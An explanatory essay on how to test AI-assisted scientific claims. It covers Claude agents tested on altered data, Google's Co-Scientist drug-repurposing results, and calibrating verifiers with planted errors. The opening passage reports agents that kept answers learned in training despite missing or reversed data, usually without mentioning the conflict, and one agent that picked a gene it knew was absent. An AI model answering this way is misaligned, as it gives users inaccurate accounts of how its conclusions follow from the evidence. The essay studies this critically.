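
Zhang and Li tested Claude agents with the original data, with the evidence missing, and with the data reversed. Only 41% of the agents' answers were right in the first case, changed or came with a warning in the second, and followed the data in the third. In one run, the agent noticed that the data no longer included the gene it needed, and chose that gene anyway as "the only option left". A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but in most of the runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

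Hiding the genes' names made the agents follow the data more often. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every name with a meaningless code, so the agents could no longer rely on what they had learned in training. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents then followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had been able to analyse the data all along, but had often answered from what they already knew.

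### A cancer drug tested on liver tissue

How cells respond to a drug in a laboratory test doesn't depend on how persuasive the case for the drug was. Gary Peltz, a scientist at Stanford University, used Google's Co-Scientist to look for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist's agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Peltz then tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

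According to Google DeepMind (2026), two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist selected blocked fibrosis, while neither of the two that Peltz chose did. The best was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that it reduced by 91% one change linked to scarring in how cells package their DNA.

This test could have gone against Co-Scientist's suggestions, and for one drug it did. It is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz does, because if two of the five drugs work, Co-Scientist's three would include both by chance 30% of the time.

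The idea of using vorinostat wasn't new either. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review of the drug family that includes vorinostat, describes a 2021 study by Özel and colleagues in which the drug lowered the activity of several genes involved in scarring in human liver cells of the type that produces scar tissue. In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics says "There is nothing new here" and describes all the drugs as well-established treatments for fibrosis in research.

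If Co-Scientist drew on the 2021 study, its suggestion and that study count as one piece of evidence. Peltz's experiment is separate evidence either way, because it produced new measurements in a different kind of tissue. The earlier study reduces the credit Co-Scientist deserves for the idea, but makes it more likely that the drug works.

The literature also matters in Co-Scientist's best-known success. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA spread so widely among bacteria. They found that the DNA makes its own protein shells, which pick up tails from viruses that infect other species (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025). Before publishing, the team gave Co-Scientist the question, and it ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses. Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms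 that the team chose a question it had already explored in the laboratory.

The experiments were done before Co-Scientist proposed its hypothesis, but it hadn't seen the results, so by Worrall's standard they were a real test. But much of the answer was already available. According to Kowatek, the team had given Co-Scientist the team's 2023 paper on how this family of DNA elements takes tails from viruses. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. Other AI systems the team tried didn't put the bits together.

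False claims can also pass laboratory tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of Co-Scientist's suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit on its own in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

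Co-Scientist proposed three further drugs as untested against this cancer, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration 18 times lower than the one needed to inhibit non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three types were inhibited only at higher concentrations than the non-cancerous cells were. The experiment supports the claim that KIRA6 acts on some leukaemia cells in a dish, which is much narrower than saying it could treat patients.

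### Checking the equation for the planets

The astronomer's derivation and the existence of the wave need separate checks. Suppose the derivation assumes that waves in the disc travel at a speed proportional to their distance from the Sun. It concludes that the wave's still points, where planets are supposed to form, are each farther from the Sun than the one before by the same factor.

Before asking for a check, the astronomer should write down what would refute the derivation. A wave takes half a period to travel from one still point to the next, so all these travel times must be equal. If the speed at distance r is kr, the time from r₁ to r₂ is:

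travel time = ln(r₂/r₁) ÷ k

Equal times then mean equal ratios, which is the derivation's conclusion. If the speed were the same everywhere, as on a guitar string, equal times would mean equal gaps. A method that still gives equal ratios in that case must contain a mistake.

Next, the astronomer needs to know how often the verifier accepts wrong derivations. A friend who knows some physics collects 20 sound derivations of similar difficulty and 20 faulty ones. Some of the faulty ones should have a wrong sign or a missing factor, and others should be sound answers to the wrong question. Mistakes that models have made are especially useful, because invented errors may be easier to notice.

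The friend rewrites all 41 derivations, including the astronomer's, in the same plain style. Each goes to the verifier in a fresh context with the same prompt, so nothing shows which one somebody hopes is right. Suppose the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 sound derivations and 4 of the 20 faulty ones. If it also accepts the astronomer's derivation, that "yes" has an estimated likelihood ratio of 90% to 20%, or 4.5. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 faulty examples, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. Even if the verifier had accepted none of the faulty derivations, the rate could be as high as 14%.

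Physicists also use planted examples to test whether they would recognise a real discovery. In 2010 a few members of the team behind LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and wrote a paper about it before learning it was fake.

The astronomer can use a different method by simulating the wave on a computer and measuring where the still points fall. The program must start from the assumptions, not the derived equation, or it may only repeat the model's own result. A Lean proof would be an even stronger check, provided that its statement matches the claim.

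None of this is evidence about whether the wave existed. The known planets don't fit the uncorrected equation very well, since with Ceres included, each distance is between 1.4 and 2.0 times the one before. A proper test needs predictions for planets around other stars, published before anyone looks.

Astronomers have already done this for a general version of the Titius–Bode formula. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used it to predict undiscovered planets in dozens of systems. A year later Chelsea Huang and Gáspár Bakos searched Kepler space telescope data for 97 of these planets and found five candidates near the predicted orbits. Some of the others may have been too small to detect, or may never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. The astronomer should therefore decide beforehand how many misses would refute the theory.

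Here the verifier is the analysis that turns a list of orbits into a verdict, and it also has to be tested with planted errors. The friend creates 100 artificial catalogues of planets at random but stable distances, and 100 in which the planets follow the theory. All 200 include realistic measurement errors and missing planets. If the analysis supports the theory for 6 of the random catalogues and 78 of the others, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 13. The friend also replaces the names of the real systems with codes, so a model that helps with the analysis can't answer from memory.

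A different method is to look for the wave itself. Radio telescopes have revealed rings and gaps in the discs around young stars, and the theory should predict where they lie. This test would add evidence because something other than the wave, such as the planets' pull on one another, might produce the same spacing between orbits. If the theory starts with a 0.1% chance of being right, passing the test on the orbits raises that to only 1.3%. Passing a test on the discs with the same likelihood ratio would raise it to about 14%, provided the two tests have unrelated errors.

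Throughout, the astronomer records every equation tried, every failed prediction, every system left out and every rejection by a verifier. If the analysis accepts 6% of wrong theories and the astronomer tries 20 unrelated wrong ones, there is a 71% chance that at least one will pass. A reader who sees only that theory will think it is far better supported than it is.

An AI agent can keep part of this record. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and links every later change to a specific piece of evidence. A comparable agent without the protocol formed and tested hypotheses but never stated a belief and updated it. The agent chooses these probabilities itself, so the astronomer should check how often its earlier hypotheses with similar probabilities were right.
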